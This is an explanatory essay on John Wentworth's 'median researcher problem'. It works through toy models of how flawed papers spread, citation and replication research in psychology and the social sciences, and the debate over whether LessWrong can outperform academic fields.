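# The Median Researcher Problem: John Wentworth's Claim About What Spreads in a Research Field

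## What Wentworth claims and how the mechanism works

The median researcher problem is the claim that researchers of roughly middling competence, rather than the most competent ones, mostly determine which work spreads in a scientific field. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), named the problem on 2 November 2024 in a post of a few paragraphs on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. The post drew about seventy comments, some of them scathing.

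Wentworth's claim is mainly about which papers spread, and only secondarily about their quality. He attributes a field's poor standards to the people who pass its papers on. If the people who share, cite and teach most of the papers cannot tell a sound one from a flawed one, flawed papers will spread at least as well as sound ones, and the people who know better will be too few to stop them. He does not argue that most researchers do bad work, or that a field's best members have bad judgement.

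Wentworth calls work that spreads easily "memetic". The word comes from "meme", the biologist Richard Dawkins's term for a piece of culture, such as a melody or an idea, that people copy from one another much as offspring inherit genes. Memetic success is how much people pass an idea or a paper on, whether or not it is right. Some readers disliked the usage. One commenter pointed out that "genetic" means that a trait is passed on through genes, not that it helps its bearers reproduce, so "memetic" ought to mean that people pick an idea up from others instead of working it out for themselves. Wentworth conceded the logic but thought the looser usage was already common, and asked what others thought. Thane Ruthenis said he had to guess the meaning and would have written "memetically viral", while habryka, ryan_b and Garrett Baker found the usage ordinary.

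A formula from ten years earlier distinguishes the two senses. *Inheritance patterns in citation networks reveal scientific memes* (Kuhn, Perc and Helbing, 2014) treats a scientific meme as a short stretch of text that papers repeat from the papers they cite. The formula multiplies a phrase's frequency, which is the share of all papers that contain it, by its propagation score. To get the propagation score, the researchers take the papers that cite at least one earlier paper containing the phrase and find the share that contain it themselves. They then divide that by the same share among papers that cite no such earlier paper. A phrase that authors keep coming up with independently gets a low propagation score even if it is very common.

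The formula does not take into account whether an idea is true. When Kuhn and colleagues ran it on the titles and abstracts of almost half a million physics papers published between 1893 and 2009, "graphene" ranked 26th and "Higgsless" ranked 50th. Higgsless models are theories of particle physics without the Higgs boson, which physicists at CERN later discovered in 2012. They were a reasonable bet when people were writing about them, and they had plenty of memetic success.

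### The example in the post

Wentworth asks the reader to imagine a field where the large majority of researchers understand statistics very poorly and do not recognise p-hacking. P-hacking means trying many analyses and reporting those that come out statistically significant, which by convention usually means that chance alone would produce a result at least that strong less than 5% of the time. That threshold keeps the risk of a false positive low for a single test, but a researcher who runs twenty independent tests on pure noise has a 64% chance of at least one "significant" result. A reader who sees only that result cannot tell that the other nineteen tests were run.

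Suppose a statistically flawed paper reports a surprising result. The field's best statisticians see the flaw and either ignore the paper or complain about it. Most readers see a significant finding that is more interesting than most, so they cite it, teach it and plan follow-up studies. The paper spreads because there are very few such statisticians, not because anyone overrules them. As Wentworth puts it, "in aggregate it's mostly the median researchers who spread the memes."

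The example is based on the replication crisis, the discovery, mainly from 2011 on, that many published findings in psychology and related fields fail when someone repeats the study. In *The Replication Crisis*, the essayist Gwern adds economics, medicine, biology and sociology to the list of fields and blames, among other things, datasets that were far too small, selective analysis, and methods that produced seemingly important results from random noise. The statistician Andrew Gelman recalls in *The competing narratives of scientific revolution* (2018) that top journals were regularly publishing papers that did not replicate, many with claims that were "silly on their face".

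Gelman also distinguishes poor practice from misconduct. A study can be hopeless from the start because the researcher does not understand the statistics, which is not an ethical failing. Wentworth's mechanism depends on the same distinction, since it involves honest people passing on what looks good to them.

The post offers little evidence, as Wentworth admits. He describes two pieces of evidence as "weakly in favor": the early warnings about statistics that changed nothing, and a comparison of students' IQs across fields. He believes the claim mainly because he has watched how people deal with research and decide what to spread. That may be a good reason for him, but a sceptical reader can't check it. One commenter asked for a proper model of how ideas spread, with claims that could turn out false.

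### A worked example

A small model is easy to build. Its numbers are assumptions chosen for illustration, and nobody has measured them in a real field.

A hypothetical field has 100 researchers, 10 of whom are experts who can spot bad statistics. Two papers come out, a sound one and a flawed one with a more striking result. Each expert shares the sound paper with probability 0.5 and never shares the flawed one. Each of the other 90 researchers shares the sound paper with probability 0.3 and the flawed one with probability 0.6. The expected number of shares is 10 × 0.5 + 90 × 0.3 = 32 for the sound paper and 90 × 0.6 = 54 for the flawed one, even though no expert shares it.

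The gap also compounds with each round of sharing. Suppose each share brings a paper two new readers, drawn from the same mix of people. Every 100 readers of the sound paper then lead to 64 in the next round, so its audience shrinks each time, while every 100 readers of the flawed paper lead to 108, so its audience keeps growing.

Two things can close the gap. One is reach, meaning how many others take up what a researcher passes on. Let *s* be the experts' share of the field's total reach. Per unit of reach, the sound paper gets 0.5*s* + 0.3(1 − *s*) and the flawed one gets 0.6(1 − *s*). These are equal when *s* is 37.5%. Since there are only 10 experts, each would need 5.4 times the reach of an ordinary colleague to reach that share.

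The other is deference. If everyone's reach stays equal but the 90 copy the experts' choices a fraction *c* of the time, the sound paper gets 32 + 18*c* shares and the flawed one gets 54 − 54*c*. The two papers get equal shares when *c* is about 31%.

Both figures are plausible. A well-known professor can easily have five times the audience of a postdoc, and people do take advice on a third of what they read. So the claim cannot be a general law about medians. It holds only in fields where the people who can judge the work have little extra reach and the rest rarely defer to them.

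### Equal votes, lab leaders and the 80/20 rule

One commenter read the post as relying on the median voter theorem, a result from political science: if voters' preferences fall along a single scale and the majority decides, the option closest to the median voter's preference beats any rival. The commenter noted that the theorem works because everyone's vote counts the same, which isn't true in a laboratory. But the post never mentions the theorem, and the mechanism doesn't need it. An election has one winner, while the mechanism adds up shares of reach. In the worked example, ninety people decide the outcome because they hold 90% of the reach, and no one person in the exact middle decides it. The commenter's point about unequal votes still applies.

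The commenter also suggested that the median lab leader matters more than the median researcher, because a leader who discourages bad practice should get a lab with good practice. Another commenter, quetzal_rainbow, put this in causal terms, saying that lab leaders "screen off" their subordinates, meaning that once you know what the leader wants, knowing the staff's views doesn't help you predict what the lab will do.

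Suppose that is right, and the 100 researchers work in ten labs where only the leader's choice counts. If one of the ten leaders can spot bad statistics, the result is still 32 to 54. Four would have to be experts for the sound paper to win. The objection changes whose competence matters, but it changes the result only if leaders are much better judges than their staff, which they may be, though seniority doesn't prove it.

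The replies to that comment raised a more serious problem for Wentworth's claim. A reader remembered a researcher who had said, before the replication crisis, that the work rested on a shaky foundation, like most research in the field, and that this was how the game was played. The reader added that lab leaders may feel even more pressure to go along, since their staff depend on them for grants and a respectable list of publications. In the worked example, the experts never pass on flawed work. If career pressure makes them pass it on as often as everyone else, the flawed paper gets 60 shares and stays ahead no matter how much reach the experts have or how faithfully the others copy them. On this account, median researchers can already see the flaw, so teaching them statistics would change very little.

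A reviewer in LessWrong's annual review of older posts rejected the hypothesis outright. Influence, the reviewer wrote, is more likely to follow something like an 80/20 distribution, and would probably look that way if one counted papers in top journals or former graduate students working in the field. As a description of influence that is plausible. It does less harm to the claim than it seems to, because it leaves open who the influential 20% are. Give 20 of the 100 researchers 80% of the reach, divided equally among them, and the result depends on how many of the 10 experts are in that group:

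| Distribution of reach | Experts' share of reach | Sound paper | Flawed paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all 100 | 10% | 32 | 54 |
| 80/20, with 2 experts among the influential 20 | 10% | 32 | 54 |
| 80/20, with 5 experts among them | 21% | 34 | 47 |
| 80/20, with all 10 experts among them | 40% | 38 | 36 |

Concentrating influence makes no difference if expertise is no more common among influential researchers than among the rest (the second row). With these numbers, the sound paper wins only if all the experts are influential; nine out of ten is not quite enough.

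### What citation studies can settle

Sociologists of science have argued for half a century about how much ordinary scientists contribute to scientific progress. The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote that experimental science progressed "thanks in great part to the work of men astoundingly mediocre". In *The Ortega Hypothesis*, Jonathan Cole and Stephen Cole (1972) tested this by looking at whose work physicists cite. They concluded that later discoveries build on the work of a relatively small number of physicists, and that even minor papers draw disproportionately on the work of eminent physicists. The Spectator (1972) reported that the Coles had "demolished" Ortega's idea.

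The opposing view took its name from Newton's remark about standing on the shoulders of giants. Nintil's blog post *Newton hypothesis* gives a blunt version, in which most science does not matter and a small elite produces the work that the next small elite builds on. *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants* (Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff, 2010) compared highly cited papers with moderately cited ones and found that, in every field, the highly cited papers were more likely to cite earlier highly cited work. This result favours the Newton hypothesis over the Ortega hypothesis if citation counts are a fair measure of impact, a condition that Bornmann and colleagues state themselves.

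These studies measure who receives citations, so they don't refute Wentworth's claim, which is about who gives them. If a thousand ordinary physicists all cite the same twenty papers, citations are extremely concentrated, even though the thousand chose which papers to cite. The Coles found that even minor papers draw on the work of eminent scientists. This finding fits equally well with ordinary researchers deferring to good judges and with scientists becoming eminent because ordinary researchers like their work.

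Wentworth takes the second view. When a commenter objected that a few big names carry disproportionate weight in many fields, he agreed, but said that when even big names present an idea their typical colleague cannot follow, "everyone just kind of shrugs and ignores them." He thinks memetic success determines who becomes a big name much more than big names determine which ideas succeed. If so, there is no reason to expect the experts in the worked example to end up among the influential 20, and the second row of the table is nearer the truth than the last. Wentworth gives no data for this either. Settling the question would require testing whether the best-known people in a field are better than their colleagues at catching flawed work, which citation counts cannot show.

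People also seem to copy one another's citations without checking them. Hoerman and Nowicke (1995), in *Secondary and Tertiary Citing*, traced errors through the literature on the Coles' paper. Mistakes in the details of references, and in what the cited works were supposed to mean, persisted from one article to the next, which suggests that authors were citing documents they had never examined. This kind of copying doesn't let the sound paper catch up. If the 90 copy an expert 31% of the time, the two papers tie, but if they copy a random colleague just as often, the sound paper still trails by about 33 to 52.

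### When people can tell whom to copy

Deferring to experts is useful only if ordinary researchers can recognise them, and one commenter argued that in some fields they easily can. More competent engineers build better machines, and a median engineer choosing whose methods to adopt can see which machines work. This is feedback from reality, meaning a test that shows whether work is right without an expert's judgement. The commenter conceded that Wentworth's problem is much harder to avoid in fields where telling good research from bad takes the same skill as doing good research. This distinction between fields seems right.

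In *All of DirectedEvolution's Comments + Replies*, DirectedEvolution, a commenter who works in biomedicine, describes technologies at different stages. Some are so new that no amount of statistical skill would make their results useful for decisions. Others, such as routine sequencing of short stretches of DNA, are so mature that software does the statistics and undergraduates can use the software without thinking. Cases like clinical trials fall in between. Their analysis has to be custom-made, and the field, by convention, defers to its best minds. The median researcher's grasp of statistics makes little difference at any of these stages.

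Garrett Baker asked how a field finds out who its best minds are. Presumably its members judge them by the median researcher's standards, which are often the number of papers, the number of citations or the h-index (a scientist has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each). A citation count is a measure of memetic success, so a researcher who defers to the most cited people is indirectly deferring to the crowd. DirectedEvolution answered that people don't have to identify the experts themselves, because they can defer to whomever their trusted colleagues defer to. That works if the chain of trust ends with someone who can judge the work, but Baker thought it sounded likely to produce groupthink.

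DirectedEvolution's deeper disagreement was about why research spreads. DirectedEvolution argued that the idea that wine is good for you caught on because it tweaks established wisdom and because the alcohol industry sponsors research supporting it, and that mediocre researchers had little to do with it. Money and politics can spread a finding well beyond its field, but they explain less about why specialists with nothing to gain would keep citing it.

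The most useful amendment came from mattwelborn, who agreed that big names mostly set a field's paradigm and standard practices. In mattwelborn's view, the median researcher has more influence over what the comment called auxiliary skills, such as statistics in social science, where the big names may have blind spots or nothing to say. This claim is narrower than Wentworth's and easier to defend. A famous social psychologist can tell a whole field what to study and still have no opinion on how many participants a study needs, so researchers will follow their colleagues on that question.

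## Psychology's statistics before and after the replication crisis

Sample size is also the issue on which psychologists ignored good advice the longest. Wentworth counts the early warnings as evidence but doesn't name anyone who gave them. They date back to about fifty years before the replication crisis.

### The early warnings

A commenter on *The median researcher problem* cited the earliest example, a 1959 paper by Theodore Sterling. Sterling warned that where researchers rely on significance tests, nonsignificant results tend to go unpublished. Other researchers, unaware of these results, repeat the study until one of them gets a significant result by chance and publishes it. Twenty laboratories that each honestly test the same false hypothesis once are as likely to produce a false positive as one p-hacker who runs twenty tests.

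Three years later the psychologist Jacob Cohen wrote about statistical power, the probability that a study finds a significant result when the effect it looks for is real. Power rises with sample size and effect size. In *A Power Primer*, Cohen (1992) describes a medium effect as one that a careful observer could see with the naked eye. For a difference between two groups, he sets it at half a standard deviation, or 7.5 points on an IQ test. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference at the usual 5% threshold, a researcher needs 64 people in each group. With 30 in each, the chance is about 48%.

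Cohen reviewed the 1960 volume of the *Journal of Abnormal and Social Psychology* and found that the average power to detect medium effects was 48%. Even psychologists who were right about such an effect had only about an even chance of getting a significant result.

Low power also makes the published findings less trustworthy. Suppose one in ten of the hypotheses in a field is true and nobody p-hacks. Out of 1,000 studies, 900 test false hypotheses, and about 45 of those come out significant by chance. With 80% power, the other 100 studies give 80 correct findings, so 64% of the significant results are right. With 37% power, they give only 37, so most of the significant results are wrong.

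In *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967), Paul Meehl raised a different problem. A physical theory usually predicts a number, so more precise measurement makes it harder for a wrong theory to pass. A psychological theory usually predicts only that one group will score higher than another, and almost any two human characteristics are at least slightly related. In data on more than 55,000 Minnesota high school seniors, he and David Lykken found significant relationships in 91% of the pairings among 45 variables such as birth order, religious preference and interest in woodworking. With a big enough sample, a worthless theory therefore has close to an even chance of a significant result in the direction it predicts. Cohen's remedy of larger samples does nothing to solve this problem and in one respect makes it worse, so the experts were not offering one simple rule that other researchers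 could have copied.

Meehl was too optimistic in thinking that up-to-date investigators were already normally expected to calculate power in advance. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (1989), in *Do Studies of Statistical Power Have an Effect on the Power of Studies?*, went back to the journal Cohen had reviewed. Median power to detect a medium effect had fallen from 0.46 in 1960 to 0.37 in 1984. Only 2 of 64 experiments mentioned power, and none estimated it. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, collected 44 reviews of power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. Average power to detect small effects was 0.24, with no upward trend.

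So what the best methodologists knew did not change what ordinary researchers did, even though the warnings circulated. Cohen published a handbook in 1969 for anyone who had taken an introductory statistics course, and citations of it rose from 4 in 1971 to 214 in 1987. The book was a memetic success by any reasonable measure, yet psychologists cited it and kept running small studies. This is a problem for a theory that says a field's standards depend on which work gets passed on.

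Even experts can read a warning without taking it in. In *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and . . .* (2026), Gelman admits reading Meehl's paper many times without noticing its comparison with physics, which Meehl italicized in the first paragraph. Gelman already agreed with Meehl about significance tests and had skimmed the paper.

### Ignorance or incentives

Cohen did not know why practice stayed the same, and found it even more of a mystery that editors and reviewers accepted the situation. Wentworth's answer is that the typical researcher did not understand the problem, and some direct evidence supports this. In seven of the studies that Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer reviewed, the researchers had predicted no effect and took a nonsignificant result as confirmation. Reviewers and editors accepted this even though median power in those tests was 0.25 for a medium effect, which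 means a typical test would miss a real effect of that size three times out of four.

Meehl described a subtler misreading of p-values, the probabilities that significance tests produce. He thought psychologists let some of their confidence that a result wasn't due to chance carry over to the theory behind it. He wrote that no competent psychologist would literally believe a theory is 99.9% certain because a result had a one-in-a-thousand probability of arising by chance.

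Smaldino and McElreath cite evidence from Vankov and colleagues that psychologists widely misunderstand power and other statistical matters. They add that these misunderstandings all seem to make positive results more likely, while misunderstandings that hurt careers are much less common. Ignorance alone should produce mistakes in both directions, so if most of the mistakes favour publication, something is probably filtering out the others.

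Smaldino and McElreath built a simulation to show how such a filter could work without anyone intending it. It contains 100 laboratories, all honest. Each has a level of effort between 1 and 100, and more effort means fewer false positives but slower work. Journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones. At each step, one old laboratory closes. The program then draws ten laboratories at random, and the most successful, usually the one with the most publications, founds a new laboratory that inherits its methods with small random changes.

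The published formulas give the size of the advantage from cutting corners. The figures below assume that one hypothesis in ten is true, that power stays at 0.8 and that nobody does replications:

| Effort | False-positive rate | Papers per 100 time steps | Share of papers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 (the starting level) | 5% | 8 | 36% |
| 15 | 20% | 20 | 69% |
| 1 (the minimum) | 67% | 68 | 88% |

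Over many generations, effort falls towards the minimum. Replication only slows the fall, even when half of all studies are replications and the penalty for a failed replication is 100 times the original laboratory's reward for publishing the paper. Some careless laboratories avoid the penalty by luck, and those have the longest publication lists. Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the simulation from its written description and found a coding error in the original. With the error fixed, nearly all research became replication for a while before novel work took over again, and effort still collapsed.

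Nobody in this simulation reads papers, so misjudging them can't affect which methods spread. The median laboratory doesn't determine what spreads either. The simulation copies the most successful of ten randomly drawn laboratories, and that laboratory comes from the bottom half of the field less than once in a thousand draws. A field can therefore end up with the standards Wentworth describes without his mechanism. That makes the incentive explanation possible, but it doesn't show that this is what happened in psychology, and Smaldino and McElreath themselves think the real cause is probably a mixture. Higginson and Munafò's model comes closer to the actual numbers. *Simple changes of individual studies can improve the reproducibility of the biomedical scientific process as a whole* summarises it as showing that researchers do best for their careers by chasing novel results with small studies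 that have 10% to 40% power, a range that includes the 24% average for small effects.

Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer attribute the fall in power between 1960 and 1984 to procedures that set a stricter threshold for each test when a study runs several. This fits the incentive story badly. The procedures guard against false positives but make significant results harder to get, so researchers who cared only about publishing would have had no reason to adopt them. Yet these procedures spread and the advice about power did not, perhaps simply because that advice was harder to follow. Adjusting a threshold takes a line of calculation, while raising power from 0.37 to 0.8 takes about three times as many participants.

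### Can researchers tell which findings will fail?

One of Wentworth's readers remembered a researcher who privately called the field's foundations shaky, but this is a single anecdote. Forecasting studies are a better test of whether typical researchers can pick out the findings that will fail to replicate. If they can, ignorance explains less of why those findings spread.

The largest test comes from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme with 865 researchers and funding from DARPA, the US defence research agency. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts for 3,000 papers. Some participants traded in a prediction market, and others discussed each paper in structured groups. Across 37 replications, the markets were right 73% of the time and the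 groups 68%. The New York Times (2026) reported that predictions were right about three-quarters of the time across 132 replications. Guessing would be right about half the time.

People outside the field can do some of this too. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, 233 people without a psychology PhD judged 27 prominent findings and were right 59% of the time, or 67% when they were also told how strong the original evidence was. The findings were different ones, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, it seems a reader can spot a fair number of weak findings just by asking whether the result is plausible and how good the evidence looks.

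This is a problem for the ignorance explanation, though a smaller one than it first appears. The SCORE figures are for pooled forecasts, and pooling can make poor judges look good. If 25 people are each right 55% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 69% of the time. Real forecasters share many of their errors, so the individuals were probably better than this example suggests, but we can't tell from the group's score how well the typical member would do alone. SCORE also began in 2019, after years of publicity about failed replications had taught people what to look for, so its forecasts are weak evidence of what psychologists could have spotted in 1984.

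Even researchers who can spot a weak finding may not bother to try. Forecasters have been asked to judge a paper and may earn money for being right. A researcher who needs a citation for an introduction has neither reason to be careful. The typical researcher today probably has a rough sense of which findings are weak but seldom has reason to use it.

### IQ gaps and feedback from reality

Wentworth's other piece of evidence compares fields. He suggests readers may have noticed that students in most fields with terrible replication rates have an average IQ at least one standard deviation (15 points) lower than students in most fields that replicate well. If typical researchers decide what spreads, fields with weaker typical researchers should have worse standards.

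A commenter replied that the gap fits the opposite theory, that only the best researchers decide what spreads, just as well. Suppose two fields have average IQs of 115 and 130, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15. About 1% of the first field and 9% of the second would exceed 150, so the second should have better standards under either theory. Telling the theories apart would require fields with different medians but the same share of exceptional people. With these averages, the first field would need a standard deviation of about 26 to match the second's share above 150, a much wider spread than in the general population. Another commenter rightly accepted the objection, which removes most of the comparison's value as evidence about medians.

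Several commenters thought the difference between the fields came more from their subject matter than from their students. Physics is the clearest example of a field that gets feedback from reality. GPS receivers depend on relativistic corrections and microwave ovens on the wave theory of light, so a serious error in either theory would have shown up in the machines. By Meehl's argument, physicists also get some of this feedback before anyone builds anything, because their theories predict numbers that can turn out wrong. Another commenter suggested that subjects where exciting results are hard to check may also attract different students, in which case the IQ gap would be a side effect of the subject matter.

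Two cases complicate the feedback explanation. Planetary scientists get little evidence because spacecraft missions are only occasional, yet one commenter considered their field sound, and thought this was because the public doesn't demand answers from it as it does from psychology and nutrition. Cancer biology ought to benefit from feedback, since drugs eventually work or fail. But The New York Times reports that fewer than half the results held up when researchers repeated 50 experiments on animals and human cells. Laboratories may not become much more careful if their mistakes show up only years later, in someone else's clinical trial.

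SCORE lets researchers compare fields directly, at least within the social sciences. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tried to replicate claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. They counted a replication as successful if it gave a significant result in the same pattern as the original, and 49% of papers passed. Small samples can't explain most of the failures, since the median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original.

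| Discipline | Papers | Replicated |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 13 | 63% |
| Political science | 15 | 52% |
| Sociology | 18 | 51% |
| Psychology | 58 | 49% |
| Business | 36 | 47% |
| Economics | 24 | 43% |

Education came first of the six disciplines and economics came last, even though economics students generally learn far more mathematics and statistics than education students do. The differences between the disciplines are not statistically significant, however, and with so few papers, a rough 95% interval runs from 37% to 89% for education and from 23% to 62% for economics. The feedback explanation predicts similar rates, since none of these fields builds machines that fail when a theory is wrong. But a sample this small could easily hide a real difference in competence, and SCORE includes no physics or engineering, so it cannot test the contrast that Wentworth and his critics were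 arguing about.

### What changed after 2011

It is not yet clear that findings have become more reliable. In the early 2010s, Brian Nosek and colleagues repeated 100 psychology studies and matched the original results 39% of the time. Psychology's replication rate in SCORE was higher, at 49%, but the two projects chose their studies differently. Tyner and colleagues found no significant change by year of publication in SCORE, but the papers they examined end in 2018, too early for many of the reforms to have had much effect.

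Journals have changed their rules. The *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* used to refuse failed replications of studies it had published. Many journals now accept registered reports, in which reviewers judge the research plan before the study begins and the journal commits to publishing the result whatever it is. That commitment removes the bias Sterling described, at least for papers that use the format. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019) cites a study by Allen and Mehler in which registered reports had far more negative results than the general literature.

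Journals have also become stricter about sharing data and code. In the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), a summary of SCORE, data were available for only 24% of 600 papers from 2009 to 2018. In economics and political science, data were available more often, and other researchers could more often get the same result from the same data. Yet economics did no better when researchers tested its claims on new data. Open data can expose mistakes in a study's analysis, but it doesn't fix a sample that is too small.

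It is harder to document how much the typical psychologist's understanding has improved over the same years. One commenter on Gelman's 2026 post complained that a doctoral student in social science, who already had a master's degree in statistics, had needed six months to a year to get used to estimating an effect directly. But the new rules don't depend on better understanding. An author who has never heard of p-hacking has much less room to do it once a journal has approved the analysis plan. The rules probably changed before the typical psychologist's understanding did, and a fairly small number of editors and reformers could change them. This counts against the idea that a field can't improve until its median researcher does.

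Editors tolerated low power for half a century and then acted after 2011, perhaps partly because a failed replication is much easier to understand than a power calculation. Readers needed some statistics to follow Cohen or Meehl, but anyone could understand that researchers had repeated 100 studies and failed to reproduce most of the results. If so, Wentworth is partly right about what held reform back, because the experts' case caught on once ordinary researchers could judge it for themselves.

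## LessWrong as a small community that might do better

Wentworth argues that a small research community of unusually smart, competent and well-informed people can "relatively-easily outperform a whole field" because it has better internal selection pressures, meaning whatever makes some ideas get passed on more than others. If a large field has to wait until its ordinary members can judge the work, a community whose ordinary members already can should recognize good work sooner.

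Wentworth thinks LessWrong looks like such a community. Its users are probably unusually intelligent, its norms require nearly everyone to know some statistics and economics, and it has fuzzier norms against predictable kinds of stupidity. He adds that people in the fields it outperforms won't necessarily recognise it as a leader.

### Does being small help?

One commenter doubted that a community's size matters. If an idea's popularity in a large field depends on its appeal to the median researcher, its popularity in a small community should depend on its appeal to the median member, so the small community does better only if it lets in better people. If communities can somehow select for better ideas than their median member would choose, the commenter asked, why assume that scientific fields don't?

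In the worked example, if both papers have equal reach, the sound paper wins once experts make up more than 37.5% of the group, whether the group has 20 members or 20,000. But a small group can reach that share when a large one can't. If the 100 experts in a field of 1,000 researchers form their own community and admit 150 others, they make up 40% of it, and the sound paper wins there by 95 shares to 90. Small size alone doesn't help. Ten people drawn at random from the same field have about a 1% chance of including the four experts they would need, and a 35% chance of including none.

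The argument then turned to gatekeeping, meaning control over who may join a community and what it publishes or promotes. Another commenter replied that small communities do their own gatekeeping, whereas thousands or even millions of people influence the incentives that decide who gets into a large field. The sceptic answered that social psychologists set most of social psychology's incentives themselves. A single gatekeeper might well do better than the median member. But when the whole community does the gatekeeping, a community of a thousand seems to be in the same position as one of a hundred thousand, so the claim that scale makes things worse needs an explanation.

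The defender answered that a few leaders can more easily act on their own goals and values when they have few people to lead. The largest institutions, by contrast, became large by following incentives, since those that didn't lost out to competitors.

The sceptic is right that large fields have their own gatekeepers. *Correcting the bias against interdisciplinary research* describes well-established fields in which recognised "elders" set the rules of excellence and reward young researchers who follow them, and those researchers eventually become elders too. The gatekeepers in such a field are the elders rather than the median researcher, and they are unlikely to change the rules because they did well under them. The founder of a small group can start with different rules, so the defence holds to that extent, provided the founder is a good judge. A bad judge can do just as much damage, and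 *Collective predictive coding as model of science* warns that a small number of people can easily bias a collective decision.

Independence protects a group from bad incentives only if the group can survive without the rewards that create them. The laboratories simulated by Smaldino and McElreath are independent, but competing for the same rewards still lowers their standards. LessWrong can largely do without such rewards, since nobody needs a journal publication to post there. One commenter saw this as the site's real chance of doing better than academia, but noted that it has bad incentives of its own.

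A small community might also do better because its members can engage with more of one another's work, which is the kind of reason the sceptic asked for. According to *Critical Contextual Empiricism for Busy People*, members of a large scientific community cannot all engage with one another's work, whereas the members of a seventeenth-century learned society perhaps could. Members of a large community have to rely on filters, so even a good judge never sees most of the work. LessWrong, Wentworth's example, has outgrown the advantage of being small. Its users wrote 4,826 posts in 2024, more than 13 a day. The site sorts them by karma, the points a post gets from users' votes, and users with more karma have stronger votes. Reach on LessWrong is therefore unequal, and it goes to people whom other members have already upvoted, much as academic reach goes to the highly cited.

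### How better methods cross from one community to another

A small community's better methods can improve a larger field only if they spread to it. *Interdisciplinarity can aid the spread of better methods between scientific communities* (Smaldino and O'Connor, 2020) explains when that happens.

In their model, each scientist uses either an adequate method, which produces research worth 1, or a superior method, which produces research worth 1 + *δ*. Scientists receive credit from reviewers in their field and tend to copy colleagues who have more of it. The reviewers' competence, *ω*, is their ability to tell better research from worse, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their bias, *α*, is the weight they put on whether the research uses their own method. When a share *p* of the community already uses the superior method, it gains ground if

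*δ* > *α*(1 − 2*p*) / ((1 − *α*)*ω*)

Users of the superior method earn (1 − *α*)*ωδ* in extra credit for quality. While they are a minority, they lose *α*(1 − 2*p*) because most reviewers prefer the other method. The formula gives these thresholds:

| Reviewers | Value needed to spread from almost no users | Share of users needed if three times as good |
|---|---|---|
| Bias 0.2, competence 0.5 | 1.5 times the old method | Almost none |
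| Bias 0.5, competence 0.8 | 2.25 times | Almost none |
| Bias 0.5, competence 0.2 | 6 times | 30% |
| Bias 0.8, competence 0.5 | 9 times | 37.5% |

In this model, all reviewers in a community are equally competent, so everyone is in effect the median researcher. The two middle rows show how much the median's competence can matter. One of Wentworth's commenters argued that textbooks, lectures and other plain explanations largely determine which ideas median researchers pass on. If such explanations raised competence from 0.2 to 0.8, a new method would need to be 2.25 times as good as the old one instead of six times.

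Smaldino and O'Connor then put two communities of 100 scientists in contact, one where 95% use the adequate method and one where 95% use the superior method. Reviewers sometimes give credit to work from the other community, or scientists sometimes copy someone there. A moderate amount of either can be enough for the superior method to take over, and copying has the stronger effect. The community the method spreads from doesn't have to be especially competent or unbiased. It may have adopted the method by accident, as long as the method is well established there.

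This helps Wentworth's case, because a small community could improve a large field even if its members are no smarter. But worse methods can also spread. If neither community can judge quality, and the one with the worse method is strongly biased toward it while the other is completely open-minded, the open-minded community adopts the worse method. This doesn't happen if the open-minded community has some ability to judge quality or some attachment to its own method. A worse method can also win if it lets people publish enough extra papers.

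Sports science provides a real case. In 2006 Batterham and Hopkins introduced a statistical method called magnitude-based inference, which they distributed as spreadsheets so people could use it without understanding it. It produces many false positives, which made small studies easier to publish. Hundreds of papers used it, including a much-cited one on the benefits of foam rolling after exercise. Statisticians began objecting within a few years, but reviewers in sports science kept approving the papers.

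The method lost ground when statisticians gained some say over what sports scientists published. Statisticians reviewing for a leading journal rejected the inventors' defence of the method, and the journal later banned the method. The inventors took their defence to another journal, where sports scientists reviewed and accepted it. Wentworth's mechanism fits this history well, since the typical reviewer couldn't judge the method. The incentive explanation also fits well, and the inventors were prominent figures who promoted the method hard.

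LessWrong has no comparable say over what psychologists publish, and if outside fields don't recognise it, they will neither credit it nor copy it. One commenter thought academics were very unlikely to recognise anything from outside academia, because they had spent their careers learning from other academics and solving problems that academics had set. Another said that every researcher already has a list of promising ideas, so an outsider has to bring something close to proof. The commenter's example was image recognition, where neural networks were out of fashion and Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton attracted followers to them only after showing in the ImageNet competition that they worked. Researchers can accept a result like that without trusting the people who produced it, so it avoids the problem of recognition.

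The model is less useful for Wentworth's own example. Smaldino and O'Connor point out that papers don't normally report p-hacking, so reviewers can't reward or punish it, however competent they are. Smaldino and O'Connor also think that critics inside social psychology drove most of the field's recent improvement, though contact with other disciplines helped.

### Is LessWrong such a community?

Several readers thought the post was flattering its audience. One wrote that any story ending with "our ingroup is smarter than everyone else" is self-serving nonsense by default. Such a conclusion can be true, but it needs more evidence than usual, and Wentworth gives no measurements of how well LessWrong picks out sound work. The same commenter observed that much of academia also has high intelligence and norms about statistics, and is harder to get into than a website people can join by writing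 some posts. The average LessWrong user also doesn't have to run a randomised trial before posting a pet theory.

The evidence on ability is weak. *Most smart and skilled people are outside of the EA/rationalist community* discusses surveys in which rationalists, the movement that LessWrong belongs to, report median IQs over 130. The blogger Scott Alexander guesses a lower average of 128, but the post doubts even that, given the apparent lack of Nobel laureates. People with high scores are also probably more willing to report them. Even if 128 is right, about 3% of the general population scores at least that high, including many academics.

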